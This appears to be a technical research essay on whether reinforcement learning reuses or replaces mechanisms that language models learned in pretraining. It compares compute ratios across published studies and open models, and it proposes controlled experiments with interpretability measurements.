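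At the batch sizes in the earlier example, the control would make about 11 times as many updates as the RL run, so it should at least use RL's lower learning rate. Researchers can also compare the RL model with an earlier control checkpoint that has had the same number of updates. The control text has to resemble the original pretraining data, so models with a public pretraining corpus are better suited to this comparison.

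Researchers would then repeat the pair with new seeds. If RL has no effect beyond that of ordinary training, the old features are equally likely to lose more of their effect in the RL run or in its control. If the researchers predicted a larger loss under RL and all five pairs show it, the probability of that result by chance is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Branches from one partly trained RL model would not count as separate pairs, because they share the same training before the split.

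Researchers could cheaply test the frozen and refitted dictionaries and the ablations on OLMo-3's released checkpoints before paying for a parity run. These checkpoints cover too little RL to decide between the hypotheses, but the test could examine why instrumental responses declined after step 450. If they declined because RL bypassed a mechanism, features that promoted them at step 450 should still be active in the final model but have less effect on its output.

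## Can small models reproduce the high-RL regime?

Running a checkpoint series past parity on a modern open model would be expensive, because RL would have to match pretraining on trillions of tokens. But ρ is a ratio, so researchers can also raise it by pretraining less. Take a model with 1 billion parameters and only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. At 6 operations per parameter and token for pretraining and 8 for RL, parity requires

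6 × 4 billion / 8 = 3 billion rollout tokens

or a million attempts of 3,000 tokens each. The two stages together use 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the earlier example of a parity run. If pretraining shrinks to nothing, ρ becomes infinite, as in the chess and Go networks that learned through RL alone. The catch is that a weak base model may respond to a lot of RL differently from a strong one.

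### Chess models with different shares of RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the usual training pipeline for chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, writing each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They then used SFT to teach the models to list possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward only if every move in the solution was correct.

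The main experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each total compute budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the split that solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If we count SFT as part of pretraining, ρ rose from 0.05 to 0.47. A law fitted to the runs gives a best RL share of about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. Pretraining is therefore the better use of compute when the budget is small, and RL becomes more worthwhile as the budget grows, but RL gets less compute than pretraining in all of these splits.

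The inefficient splits are more useful for studying persistence, and some of them probably did pass parity. A thousand RL steps produced about 2 million attempts. RL takes 10 operations per parameter per token, including the extra forward pass in Shen and colleagues' version of GRPO. If an attempt averaged 300 tokens, including the position, a thousand steps took 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations for the smallest of these models, twice the lowest pretraining compute in the sweep. The learning rate was also high (10⁻⁵). The longest runs, at 5,000 steps, could move a weight by up to 0.05, more than half the limit of 0.09 in the frontier-sized example.

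Shen and colleagues found that the rank correlation between pretraining loss and puzzle accuracy after RL strengthened from −0.93 at low RL compute to −0.99 at high RL compute. If RL replaced what pretraining had built, the quality of pretraining should matter less as RL continues. Some of the high-compute values are extrapolations, and larger models have both lower loss and more capacity to learn from RL. But model size can't explain the results from ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model, where runs with lower pretraining loss also tended to have higher estimated performance ceilings. Those ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. These results favor the view that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms, though a better base could also make it easier for RL to build new ones.

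### Moves that were almost absent

Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 50-million-parameter model assigned to each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that already ranked in the top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that already had a high probability. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and by step 750 of RL the right move ranked first.

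These changes were not a uniform sharpening, in which RL would raise every probability to the same power α and rescale:

π_RL(move) ∝ π_SFT(move)^α

At step 750 the best fit was α = 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. RL changed the model's preferences differently from one position to the next.

RL can still reinforce a move that the model rarely plays. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 28% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.96⁸), so RL has some successes to reinforce, at least in short puzzles. The models' written reasoning also suggests that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms. After RL, the models considered more alternatives and better ones, but they didn't search much deeper and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. RL seems to have improved how they choose among moves more than their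 ability to look ahead, though a new mechanism for evaluating positions could have the same effect.

Shen and colleagues also checked their main result outside chess. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics-heavy text, took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL. Checkpoints with longer pretraining again improved faster during RL and reached higher accuracy after it. The RL stage lasted up to 3,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each. If every attempt had used the full 4,096 tokens, ρ would have been about 1.7 for the earliest checkpoint and 0.08 for the last, so one RL recipe can cover a twentyfold range of ρ with little compute.

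### RL before pretraining has finished

Every model in that study went through SFT before RL, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL.

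After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. If the run made ten passes through 80,000 problems, with 32 attempts per problem and 200 tokens per attempt, ρ was about 2 for the 4-billion-token checkpoint and 0.17 for the fully pretrained model.

The increase to 18% overstates what a typical run achieves. According to the study's companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the results for the earliest checkpoints come from the best of four seeds, and some seeds didn't improve on the base model at all. The increase also isn't evidence of a new ability. If the base model had a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve 48% of them at least once in 32 attempts, so RL would have had many correct answers to reinforce.

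Different seeds can also produce similar training rewards but different test results. Bansal and colleagues compared two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint with nearly identical training rewards. One improved substantially on the test problems. The other barely improved with one attempt per problem and got worse with 32. That run also earned little more than the small reward for correct formatting on held-out problems similar to the training set. It may have memorized answers over repeated passes through the same problems, while the successful run learned to calculate. The discrepancy disappeared for checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining.

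This pair would be a good test case for mechanism measurements. If the explanation is right, ablating the base model's arithmetic features should lower training accuracy much more in the successful run than in the failed one. If accuracy fell equally in both runs, either the explanation is wrong or the measurement is too coarse to detect a difference that matters.

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, RL widened the range of problems the model could solve only when SFT had not come first. Applied directly, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine them. The chess results are consistent with this. The larger models had all gone through SFT, and their pass@16 stayed nearly flat during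 RL.

The wider range may not be a sign of takeover. RL could have raised pass@32 just by making the model more likely to use strategies that the base model would have found in 1,000 attempts. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, because RL taught the answer format directly, while the base model had to infer it from eight examples in its prompt.

On six benchmarks outside mathematics, the RL models performed about as well as their base models, while SFT lowered the average by 4 to 8 points. If ρ really reached about 2, the result is encouraging for persistence, because even heavy RL left most other abilities usable. But an early checkpoint has few abilities outside mathematics to lose, and the mechanisms most at risk are the ones RL trains.

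### Long RL on a finished model

Nvidia ran RL for an unusually long time on a small, fully pretrained model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive RL stages on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

A penalty discouraged the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimizer. Each reset let the model move further from its starting point. A study that keeps the original reference throughout might therefore find that more pretrained mechanisms survive simply because the penalty keeps the model close to that starting point.

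The model improved by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. On several harder types of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which the report attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. If that is right, even prolonged RL didn't give the model the skills or knowledge it lacked for these puzzles.

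Its successor stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that more training of the same kind then made the model worse at mathematics, while sampling 512 attempts per problem instead of 16 made it improve again. One reason is that small groups of attempts miss rare successes. A strategy the model uses 1% of the time is absent from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. A plateau therefore doesn't show that RL has exhausted what the base model offers, or that RL can't build anything more.

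The number of attempts doesn't always make such a difference. Bansal and colleagues reached similar final accuracy with 5 and 64 attempts per problem, even on a subset that was hard for their model. More attempts may help mainly after RL has exhausted the strategies that are easier to find. A study that measures mechanisms should record the number of attempts per problem, since one run could reinforce much rarer strategies than another with the same ρ.

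Even this long run was far from parity. Its 3,000 steps used at most about 100 billion tokens, with 256 problems per step, 16 attempts per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. If the underlying Qwen model saw 18 trillion tokens in pretraining, ρ was below 0.01. But each step included four weight updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a weight could move by up to 0.024, about a quarter of the limit in the frontier-sized example. Nvidia released the model, so researchers can test its mechanisms without paying for the RL. They would need to compare it with both the distilled model and the original Qwen base, because distillation may have changed the mechanisms before RL began.

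### Can a weak base stand in for a strong one?

A strong base model can already do much of what RL rewards, so it may need fewer new mechanisms. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, provide evidence on this from a setting where they controlled all the training data. They generated word problems from graphs of arithmetic steps, which let them set the number of steps and check every intermediate value. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems.

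In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 steps. RL improved pass@1 on these problems but not pass@128. RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model only occasionally solved, also raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 steps. RL on problems of 17 to 20 steps was much less effective, because the base model almost never solved them.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL stage fixed and varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. RL helped most when the base model was partly competent. With a share of 20%, RL raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. It added less when pretraining covered the harder problems more thoroughly, and the reward hardly improved during RL when pretraining included almost none of them.

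The base model also needed some exposure to the subject matter. Zhang and colleagues pretrained it on long problems about one setting, such as animals in zoos, but only the simplest problems about another, such as teachers in schools. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL couldn't teach the model to solve long problems about it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on 20-step problems. Some correct solutions to the harder problems had structures unlike those the model had learned in the first setting. As with the learned shortcuts in symbol rewriting, these may be new combinations of old operations.

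The effect of RL depended on how hard the tasks were for the particular base model, both in the chess study and in the study that found RL adds less to a stronger base, although their results seem to conflict. Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining made RL more effective on chess puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which no model had mastered. On the easiest puzzles, their best-pretrained models soon had little left to gain.

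Small-model experiments are a weaker analogy for frontier training if researchers give every base model the same tasks. Frontier developers can supply harder tasks as a model improves, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. A strong base model trained on hard enough tasks might need new mechanisms as much as a weak one trained on easy tasks.

Pretraining data can also matter more than model size. Bansal and colleagues found that direct RL was less effective on competition problems than on grade-school ones. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL, whereas enlarging the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters did not. Two base models with the same pretraining compute can therefore be very different starting points for RL.

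Two runs with the same ρ can also differ in how far RL can move the weights relative to pretraining. In the chess study, the smallest pretraining budget gave the 20-million-parameter model about 1,000 updates at an average learning rate of roughly 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, for a movement limit of 0.55. A thousand RL steps had a limit of 0.01, or about 2% of that. In the frontier-sized example, RL's limit was about 0.1% of pretraining's at parity. Experiments on a weak base model may therefore overstate how much RL disrupts pretrained mechanisms.

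Experiments with weak base models are more convincing when they find reuse than when they find takeover, because a weak model has more need for new mechanisms and its old ones have had less training. If a weak model still relies on its old mechanisms after RL at ρ = 2, a stronger model will probably do the same at that ratio. If RL replaces them, the cause may be that they worked poorly to begin with. Even a finding of reuse may not carry over to the frontier, where RL involves far more total updates and longer tasks than in any of these experiments.

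### A grid of pretraining and RL budgets

The studies above measure only behavior. The missing experiment varies pretraining and RL independently and makes the same internal measurements for every combination. With a 1-billion-parameter model and four budgets for each stage, ρ would take these values:

| RL compute, as the equivalent number of pretraining tokens | 10 billion pretraining tokens | 30 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
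|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 300 billion | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Each column shows the effect of giving one base model more RL. Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, both budgets grow thirtyfold while ρ stays at 1, which tests whether the outcome depends on the ratio rather than the size of the budgets.

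In every cell, researchers would repeat the ablations, recovery test and refitted dictionary proposed for the checkpoint series. The hypotheses predict different patterns:

| Hypothesis | Down a column, as RL increases | Along the diagonal, at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Recovery fraction stays level, and ablating old mechanisms does as much damage as before | High recovery throughout, perhaps lower for the weakest base |
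| Gradual takeover that depends on ρ | Both decline steadily | About the same in all four cells |
| Gradual takeover that depends on the total amount of RL | Both decline steadily | Declines as the budgets grow |
| Takeover only where the base is weak | Both decline for the weaker bases and stay level for the stronger ones | Rises with pretraining |
| Threshold | Both stay level, then drop steeply | All four cells on the same side of the drop if it depends on ρ |

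Suppose the recovery fractions along the diagonal are 0.45, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.80. An experimenter who had tested only the first base model would conclude that RL at parity replaces about half of the pretrained machinery. All four results together would suggest that stronger base models reuse more of theirs, and that the first result is weak evidence about the frontier. If all four values were close to 0.45, small-model experiments at high ρ would be much more informative.

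To test for a threshold, researchers would compare where the drop occurs in each column. If it comes at 30 billion tokens of RL for the weakest base model and at 300 billion for the one with 100 billion tokens of pretraining, both drops occur at ρ = 3. If it comes at 100 billion in every column, the total amount of RL predicts the drop better than ρ does. Four budgets can locate the drop only roughly, but extra checkpoints would locate it more precisely.

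The problem generator that Zhang and colleagues used suits this experiment because researchers can adjust the number of steps in each problem until each base model solves, say, 20% of its training problems. Researchers should also test every model on the same set of problems, so that a difference between experimental conditions can't come from the test alone.

The mechanism has to exist in all four base models before RL begins. The doubt feature might be missing after 10 billion tokens, and researchers then couldn't test whether it persists. A safer choice is the mechanism that carries an intermediate result to a later step. Suppose a solution first finds that there are 2 elephants and later adds 6 other animals. Researchers could find the features that represent the 2 in the base model, change them to represent 5, and check whether the model writes 11 instead of 8. They would repeat the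 intervention after RL. If it no longer changed the total although the model still solved the problem, RL would have moved the calculation elsewhere or given the model another route to the answer.

Researchers should lower the learning rate to near zero by the end of each pretraining budget, as Shen and colleagues did for their math checkpoints. Bansal and colleagues took their early checkpoints from the middle of a longer run, when the learning rate was still high, so some of the mechanisms in those checkpoints may have been unusually unsettled. A second version of the grid should put SFT before RL, because that order changed the behavioral results.

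Mid-training, an intermediate stage of next-token training on selected problems, also needs its own label. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a budget between mid-training and RL. Their largest budget was equivalent to 20 billion pretraining tokens. If all of it went to RL, ρ was at most 2, because they counted every attempt as if it had the maximum length. If 80% went to RL and the rest to mid-training, ρ was 16/(10 + 4), or about 1.1. With larger budgets, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, while a small share of RL after mid-training gave the best pass@1 on moderately hard ones. Mid-training can build mechanisms that researchers would wrongly credit to RL if they compared the final model with the original base model.

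**Cost.** One pretraining run can supply all four base models, and one long RL run from each can supply a whole column. For one seed, this takes 300 billion tokens of pretraining and the equivalent of 1,200 billion for RL. Control runs that continue next-token training instead of RL add another 1,200 billion. Five seeds then cost

5 × 2,700 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

This is about 1.5% of the compute for the frontier-sized parity run, excluding the internal measurements, the brief final stages of pretraining and the version with SFT. If the full grid requires too much compute, researchers should run the four diagonal cells and the first column first, because these test the analogy and the effect of more RL separately. The weakest base model may need more than five seeds, since Bansal and colleagues found that runs from early checkpoints could fail without any sign in the training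 reward. Researchers should also report failed runs, because omitting them could make RL look more dependent on pretrained mechanisms than it usually is.

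## Why can open-weight models mislead?

Until someone runs such a grid, most evidence about persistence will come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. These models may differ from frontier models in how much RL they received, how its effects reached the released weights, what the base model had already learned, and which settings and tasks the developers chose. Most of these differences make pretrained mechanisms look more durable than they may be at the frontier, but a few make them look less durable.

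### Too little RL

The best-documented case is OLMo 3, a model family from the nonprofit institute Ai2. Its Think models reason at length before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours and token counts for every training stage. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe the recipes for two larger open models of the same names, from Prime Intellect and Nvidia respectively.

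| Model | Pretraining | RL | Estimated ρ | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 6 trillion tokens, 1.05 million GPU-hours | 0.56 billion tokens, 5,700 GPU-hours | 0.0001 | Checkpoints from every stage |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 6 trillion tokens, 234,000 GPU-hours | 8.7 billion tokens, 9,800 GPU-hours | 0.002 | Checkpoints from every stage |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 6 trillion tokens, 1.05 million GPU-hours | 18.7 billion tokens, 95,900 GPU-hours | 0.004 | Checkpoints from every stage |
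| INTELLECT-3 | Not disclosed by Prime Intellect, which started from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base | 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens per step, 200 GPU-hours per step | Below 0.06, assuming 20 trillion pretraining tokens | Final model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion tokens | 8,192 attempts of up to 64K tokens per step | At most 0.036 per 1,000 steps | Base and final model |

The estimates count operations as in the earlier examples. For the last two models, they assume that every attempt reached the maximum length, so the true values are lower. The bound for INTELLECT-3 also assumes that RL filled the project's two months, although that time included SFT and experiments.

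The RL share of OLMo 3's training depends on how it is measured. Ai2 used 0.35 GPU-hours on RL for each GPU-hour on pretraining across the whole project, but only 0.09 in the final training runs. Measured in operations instead of GPU-hours, the ratio was about 0.004 for the 32B Think model. The final-run ratio is lower than the project ratio because it excludes experiments and failed runs, which took over 90% of Ai2's RL hours and did not update the released weights. The ratio in operations is lower still because generation was slow and hardware sat idle. The GPUs that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts to finish. A laboratory with the same efficiency could spend as much GPU time on RL as on pretraining and still reach a ρ of only 0.05.

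A low dose of RL biases the results toward finding that pretrained mechanisms survive, because at ρ = 0.004 RL may have barely begun to replace them. Open developers would need to run the same recipes much longer to close this gap. Each RL step of INTELLECT-3 took about 1,500 seconds, so under the assumptions in the table, Prime Intellect's cluster would have needed about 2.7 years to reach parity.

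Comparing the 32B Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3 is an easy first check of whether more RL weakens pretrained mechanisms. The two models share a base and an initial SFT stage, but Think's RL processed 33 times as many tokens. If a pretrained mechanism has lost more of its causal effect in Think, the additional RL could be the reason, but so could differences in the training data or Instruct's extra round of SFT. A better-controlled test would continue RL on one of the models and measure whether the mechanism weakens further.

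### Weights that did not come from a single RL run

Researchers often call a model a "reasoning model" without asking how it learned to reason. The Llama model with the backtracking direction learned to reason by imitating R1's solutions, and so did the models in which Park and colleagues found new attention heads. Imitating unfamiliar text usually changes a network more than RL does, so treating these models as products of RL biases researchers toward concluding that pretrained mechanisms don't survive it.

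The same problem can affect models that went through RL. Before RL, INTELLECT-3 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 217 billion tokens, mostly reasoning written by a version of R1. The peak learning rate was 50 times that used in RL. Comparing INTELLECT-3 with its base would therefore mostly measure the effects of SFT. Comparing the checkpoints from immediately before and after RL avoids this problem, if the developer has released them.

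In 2026, several leading open developers adopted a procedure that breaks the link between RL and the released weights more thoroughly. Xiaomi introduced it in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Developers fine-tune the base model with SFT to get a common starting point.
2. They make several copies and train each one with RL in a single domain, such as mathematics, coding or web search. These copies become the teachers.
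3. They give another copy, the student, a prompt from one of the domains, and the student writes its own answer.
4. The teacher for that domain processes the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens.
5. An update makes a token more likely if the teacher assigned it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher assigned it a lower one.
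6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 across all the domains and release the student.

The signal for token *y*ₜ, given the preceding text *s*ₜ, is

*A*ₜ = log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log π_student(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Suppose the student has written that 347 × 8 is 2,676, and its next word is "Wait". The student had given "Wait" a probability of 0.1, and the mathematics teacher gives it 0.4. The signal is ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, so "Wait" becomes more likely. If the student had instead written "so", with a probability of 0.6 against the teacher's 0.15, the signal would have been about −1.39. The signal is zero when the two probabilities are equal. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on the method, caps the signal in both directions to keep training stable.

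Developers use distillation in different ways. By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary RL reward to the teacher's signal. DeepSeek previously finished training with one RL stage that mixed all domains, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation "entirely replaced" that stage. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and trained the student to match their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token it wrote.

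Nvidia's student had already gone through RL in many domains before distillation began. Nvidia then ran two rounds of distillation, and some teachers in the second round started from the first round's student. The software teacher branched off from the base model and had its own SFT, while the general reasoning teacher trained on 40 billion tokens written mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Pro before any further RL.

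### What does the student inherit?

Student models can closely match their teachers' scores. Xiaomi's student closed at least 87% of the gap to the best teacher on each of the six benchmarks where that teacher came from RL. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the best teacher came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the student closed only 32% of the gap.

Nvidia's results are similar. Its search teacher had also learned from examples, and the student closed 10% of the gap between them on BrowseComp. When Nvidia first gave the student a little SFT on data like the teacher's, the student closed 67% of the gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this SFT hardly helped, and the student closed only 17% of the gap to the general reasoning teacher. Nvidia's explanation is that the student rarely writes the kind of reasoning this teacher had learned from new data,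 so the teacher has little useful to score.

This modestly supports the idea that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms. If RL mainly makes a teacher prefer solutions that the student can already write, the student should be able to learn those preferences from its own attempts. Skills that a teacher gained from outside examples should transfer less well, and they did. However, the benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as in how the teachers learned, and the scores do not show which mechanisms the students use.

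A distilled student can match its teacher's tokens without copying the teacher's internals. Suppose RL built a new mechanism for checking arithmetic in the mathematics teacher, and the student learned to write "Wait" in the same places using a doubt feature it already had. Anyone who examined only the student would conclude that RL had built no new mechanism. Distillation might also rewire the student in ways that researchers then attribute to RL, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

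Distillation seems to change the weights more than RL does, but it still preserves most of their large-scale structure. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and training on mathematics problems. On-policy distillation left 51.6% of the weights unchanged and RL left 77.2%, while the preceding SFT had left only 8.1%. In a representative layer, the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly rotated by about 1 degree under distillation, less than half a degree under RL and more than 10 degrees under SFT.

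Distillation also complicates the meaning of ρ. If ten teachers each receive RL at ρ = 0.1 and distilling them into a student takes another 0.02, the developer has used slightly more compute on these stages than on pretraining, yet no network has received more than a tenth of its pretraining compute in RL. The developer could therefore correctly claim parity for the project as a whole, even though no model in it reached parity. Researchers studying mechanisms should add up the training that a particular model's weights went through, and list RL and distillation separately.

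The best check is to run the same ablations on the teachers and the student. If the old mechanism no longer has an effect in a teacher but still has one in the student, the released model is misleading about what RL did to that mechanism. Nvidia's list of weights for release includes the base model, the final model and a reward model, but none of the specialized teachers, so outsiders would have to retrain the teachers from the published recipe. A rougher check is to compare two models from Nvidia's next generation. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Super went through multi-teacher distillation after RL and Lightning did not. But they are separate models, so a difference between them could have other causes.

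Not every leading developer uses this method. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* lists several 2026 models with other recipes. GLM-5 went through successive RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. MAI-Thinking-1's developers trained three specialists with RL, combined them through SFT on the specialists' solutions, and then ran RL again. Nathan Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on OLMo 3, say that OLMo 3's simple sequence of SFT, DPO and RL does not represent what frontier laboratories do. So the open model that is easiest to study may be unusual, and researchers need to know how a frontier model was trained before they choose an open model to compare it with.

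### Base models that have already learned to reason

Many recent base models were trained on worked solutions, synthetic exam questions or records of agents using tools as well as ordinary text, though the term "base model" suggests ordinary text alone. If RL then makes such a model reason well, researchers will find the relevant features in the base model and correctly conclude that RL reused them. But they may wrongly assume that the features came from training on ordinary text.

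Nvidia included SFT-style examples of code, science and general tasks in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data. It also generated new questions from the training sets of public benchmarks and added explanations to some of the answers. In a test on a related base model, 100 billion tokens of further pretraining with this kind of data raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Nvidia used step-by-step answers from a Qwen reasoning model for questions about moral situations. DeepSeek added agent data to V4 during mid-training.

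A mechanism that RL built in one model could enter another through pretraining data. Suppose RL teaches model A a new method of checking its work, and model B learns to imitate that method by pretraining on A's solutions. If RL then strengthens the method in B, researchers who studied only B would see RL reusing a pretrained mechanism and miss that the mechanism first arose through RL in A.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the recovery fraction. Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems after general pretraining, 50% after mid-training and 80% after RL. If researchers can reach 77% using mechanisms from the mid-trained base, they recover 27 of the 30 points gained since then, or 0.90. If they can reach only 53% using mechanisms from the earlier checkpoint, they recover 33 of 60 points, or 0.55. Both fractions are correct, but using the mid-trained baseline means counting everything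 learned in mid-training as part of the pretrained base.

Frontier base models seem likely to train on outputs from RL-trained models, as some open models do. If so, those open models are the right comparison for predicting whether mechanisms in a frontier base model survive RL. But they can mislead in tests of the persona selection model, which relies on mechanisms learned by simulating the people and characters in ordinary text. If an open model learned a checking routine by copying an RL-trained model, counting that routine as pretrained would bias such a test toward finding that pretrained mechanisms persist.

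OLMo 3 is well suited to testing whether ordinary text alone produces the doubt feature. Its developers wanted a base model that later training could easily teach to use its reasoning and tool-use abilities. Wolfe explains in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that they mostly reserved structured data, such as question-and-answer pairs, for mid-training. Ai2 has released all the training data, along with checkpoints from before and after that stage. Researchers can search for the feature in the earlier checkpoint and search the mid-training data for solutions that contain "Wait". They could then run the same RL from both checkpoints. If the feature appears only after mid-training, ordinary text probably didn't produce it on its own.

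The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) also describes a branch called RL-Zero, in which RL starts directly from the finished base model. Despite the name, this removes only the effects of SFT and DPO, not those of mid-training, which the base model has already undergone.

### Cautious settings and short tasks

Experiments with low learning rates tend to overstate how well pretrained mechanisms survive if frontier laboratories use higher ones. The earlier limits on how far a weight can move also assume the Adam optimizer, but Prime Intellect used Muon, which computes an update for a whole matrix at once instead of for each weight separately. DeepSeek pretrained V4 mostly with Muon as well. We don't know whether pretrained mechanisms survive RL better or worse with Muon, so researchers should repeat at least one short run with both optimizers.

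Many RL recipes also penalize drift from a reference copy, as Nvidia's long run did. In the account that Shen and colleagues give of this constraint, the size of the total weight change ΔW satisfies

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2δ/μ)

where δ is the allowed drift in the model's outputs and μ measures how strongly the outputs react to a change in the weights. Allowing four times as much drift doubles the possible change. With a fixed reference, even a run at ρ = 1 may stop moving at this limit. Running RL with and without the penalty would show how much it protects old mechanisms.

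Other limits in the recipes don't keep a model near its base. When Prime Intellect computes an update, it ignores tokens whose probability has shifted too much between the copy of the model that generated them and the copy being trained. This keeps individual steps stable, but many small steps can still move the model far from its base.

Researchers with little hardware often freeze each original matrix *W* and train a small addition to it, *BA*, called an adapter. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the addition has rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as *W*. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. Freezing the old weights makes old mechanisms more likely to remain present, but they can still lose their causal role, because the addition can cancel the connection through which an old feature acted. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT with a small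 adapter changed patterns of feature activity more than RL on all the weights did.

How well an adapter approximates full training may depend on the training method. Shen and colleagues confined training to 16 directions per matrix, taken from an early part of the run. On-policy distillation worked as well as before, but SFT got noticeably worse. Nobody seems to have done this comparison for RL at high ρ, where a small adapter might lack the capacity for a new mechanism. A study that uses adapters should therefore include at least one run that trains all the weights.

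The choice of tasks may matter more than any of these settings. Most of the mechanism studies use short mathematics problems, and ordinary text contains many worked solutions to such problems. Nvidia's software teacher, by contrast, worked through up to 200 turns of commands and results in a single attempt. Ordinary text contains few complete records of such work, so RL may have less to reuse. Xiaomi found that RL on about 120,000 coding environments also improved mathematics and general reasoning, which is some evidence that these tasks share mechanisms. But the scores don't show whether any shared mechanisms came from pretraining or from RL.

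To test agent work directly, researchers could look for a feature in the base model that represents a failed software test. They would change it to represent a pass and check whether the agent submits its code instead of continuing to fix it. If the change makes the agent submit before RL but not after, and the agent still responds correctly to real failures, RL has moved that decision to another mechanism.

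| Source of error | Likely bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low ρ | Toward persistence | Continue RL from one checkpoint and measure the trend |
| SFT or distillation counted as RL | Usually against persistence | Compare checkpoints immediately before and after RL |
| Multi-teacher distillation | Unknown | Run the same ablations on teachers and student |
| Reasoning data in the base | Toward persistence, if the claim concerns ordinary text | Repeat the test on a checkpoint from before mid-training |
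| Low learning rate or penalty for drift | Toward persistence | Vary each one at the same ρ |
| Different optimizer | Unknown | Repeat a short run with Adam and Muon |
| Small adapters | Toward persistence, mainly of features and connections | Train all the weights in a matched run |
| Short mathematics tasks | Toward persistence | Intervene on features during long agent tasks |

### Which conclusions are safe?

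The small studies of open models still use much the same learning rule as some very large models. DeepSeek used GRPO to train V4's specialists, Nvidia used a version of it for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Prime Intellect also scored each attempt against the average of its group. The closed laboratories may have changed the rule in ways we can't see.

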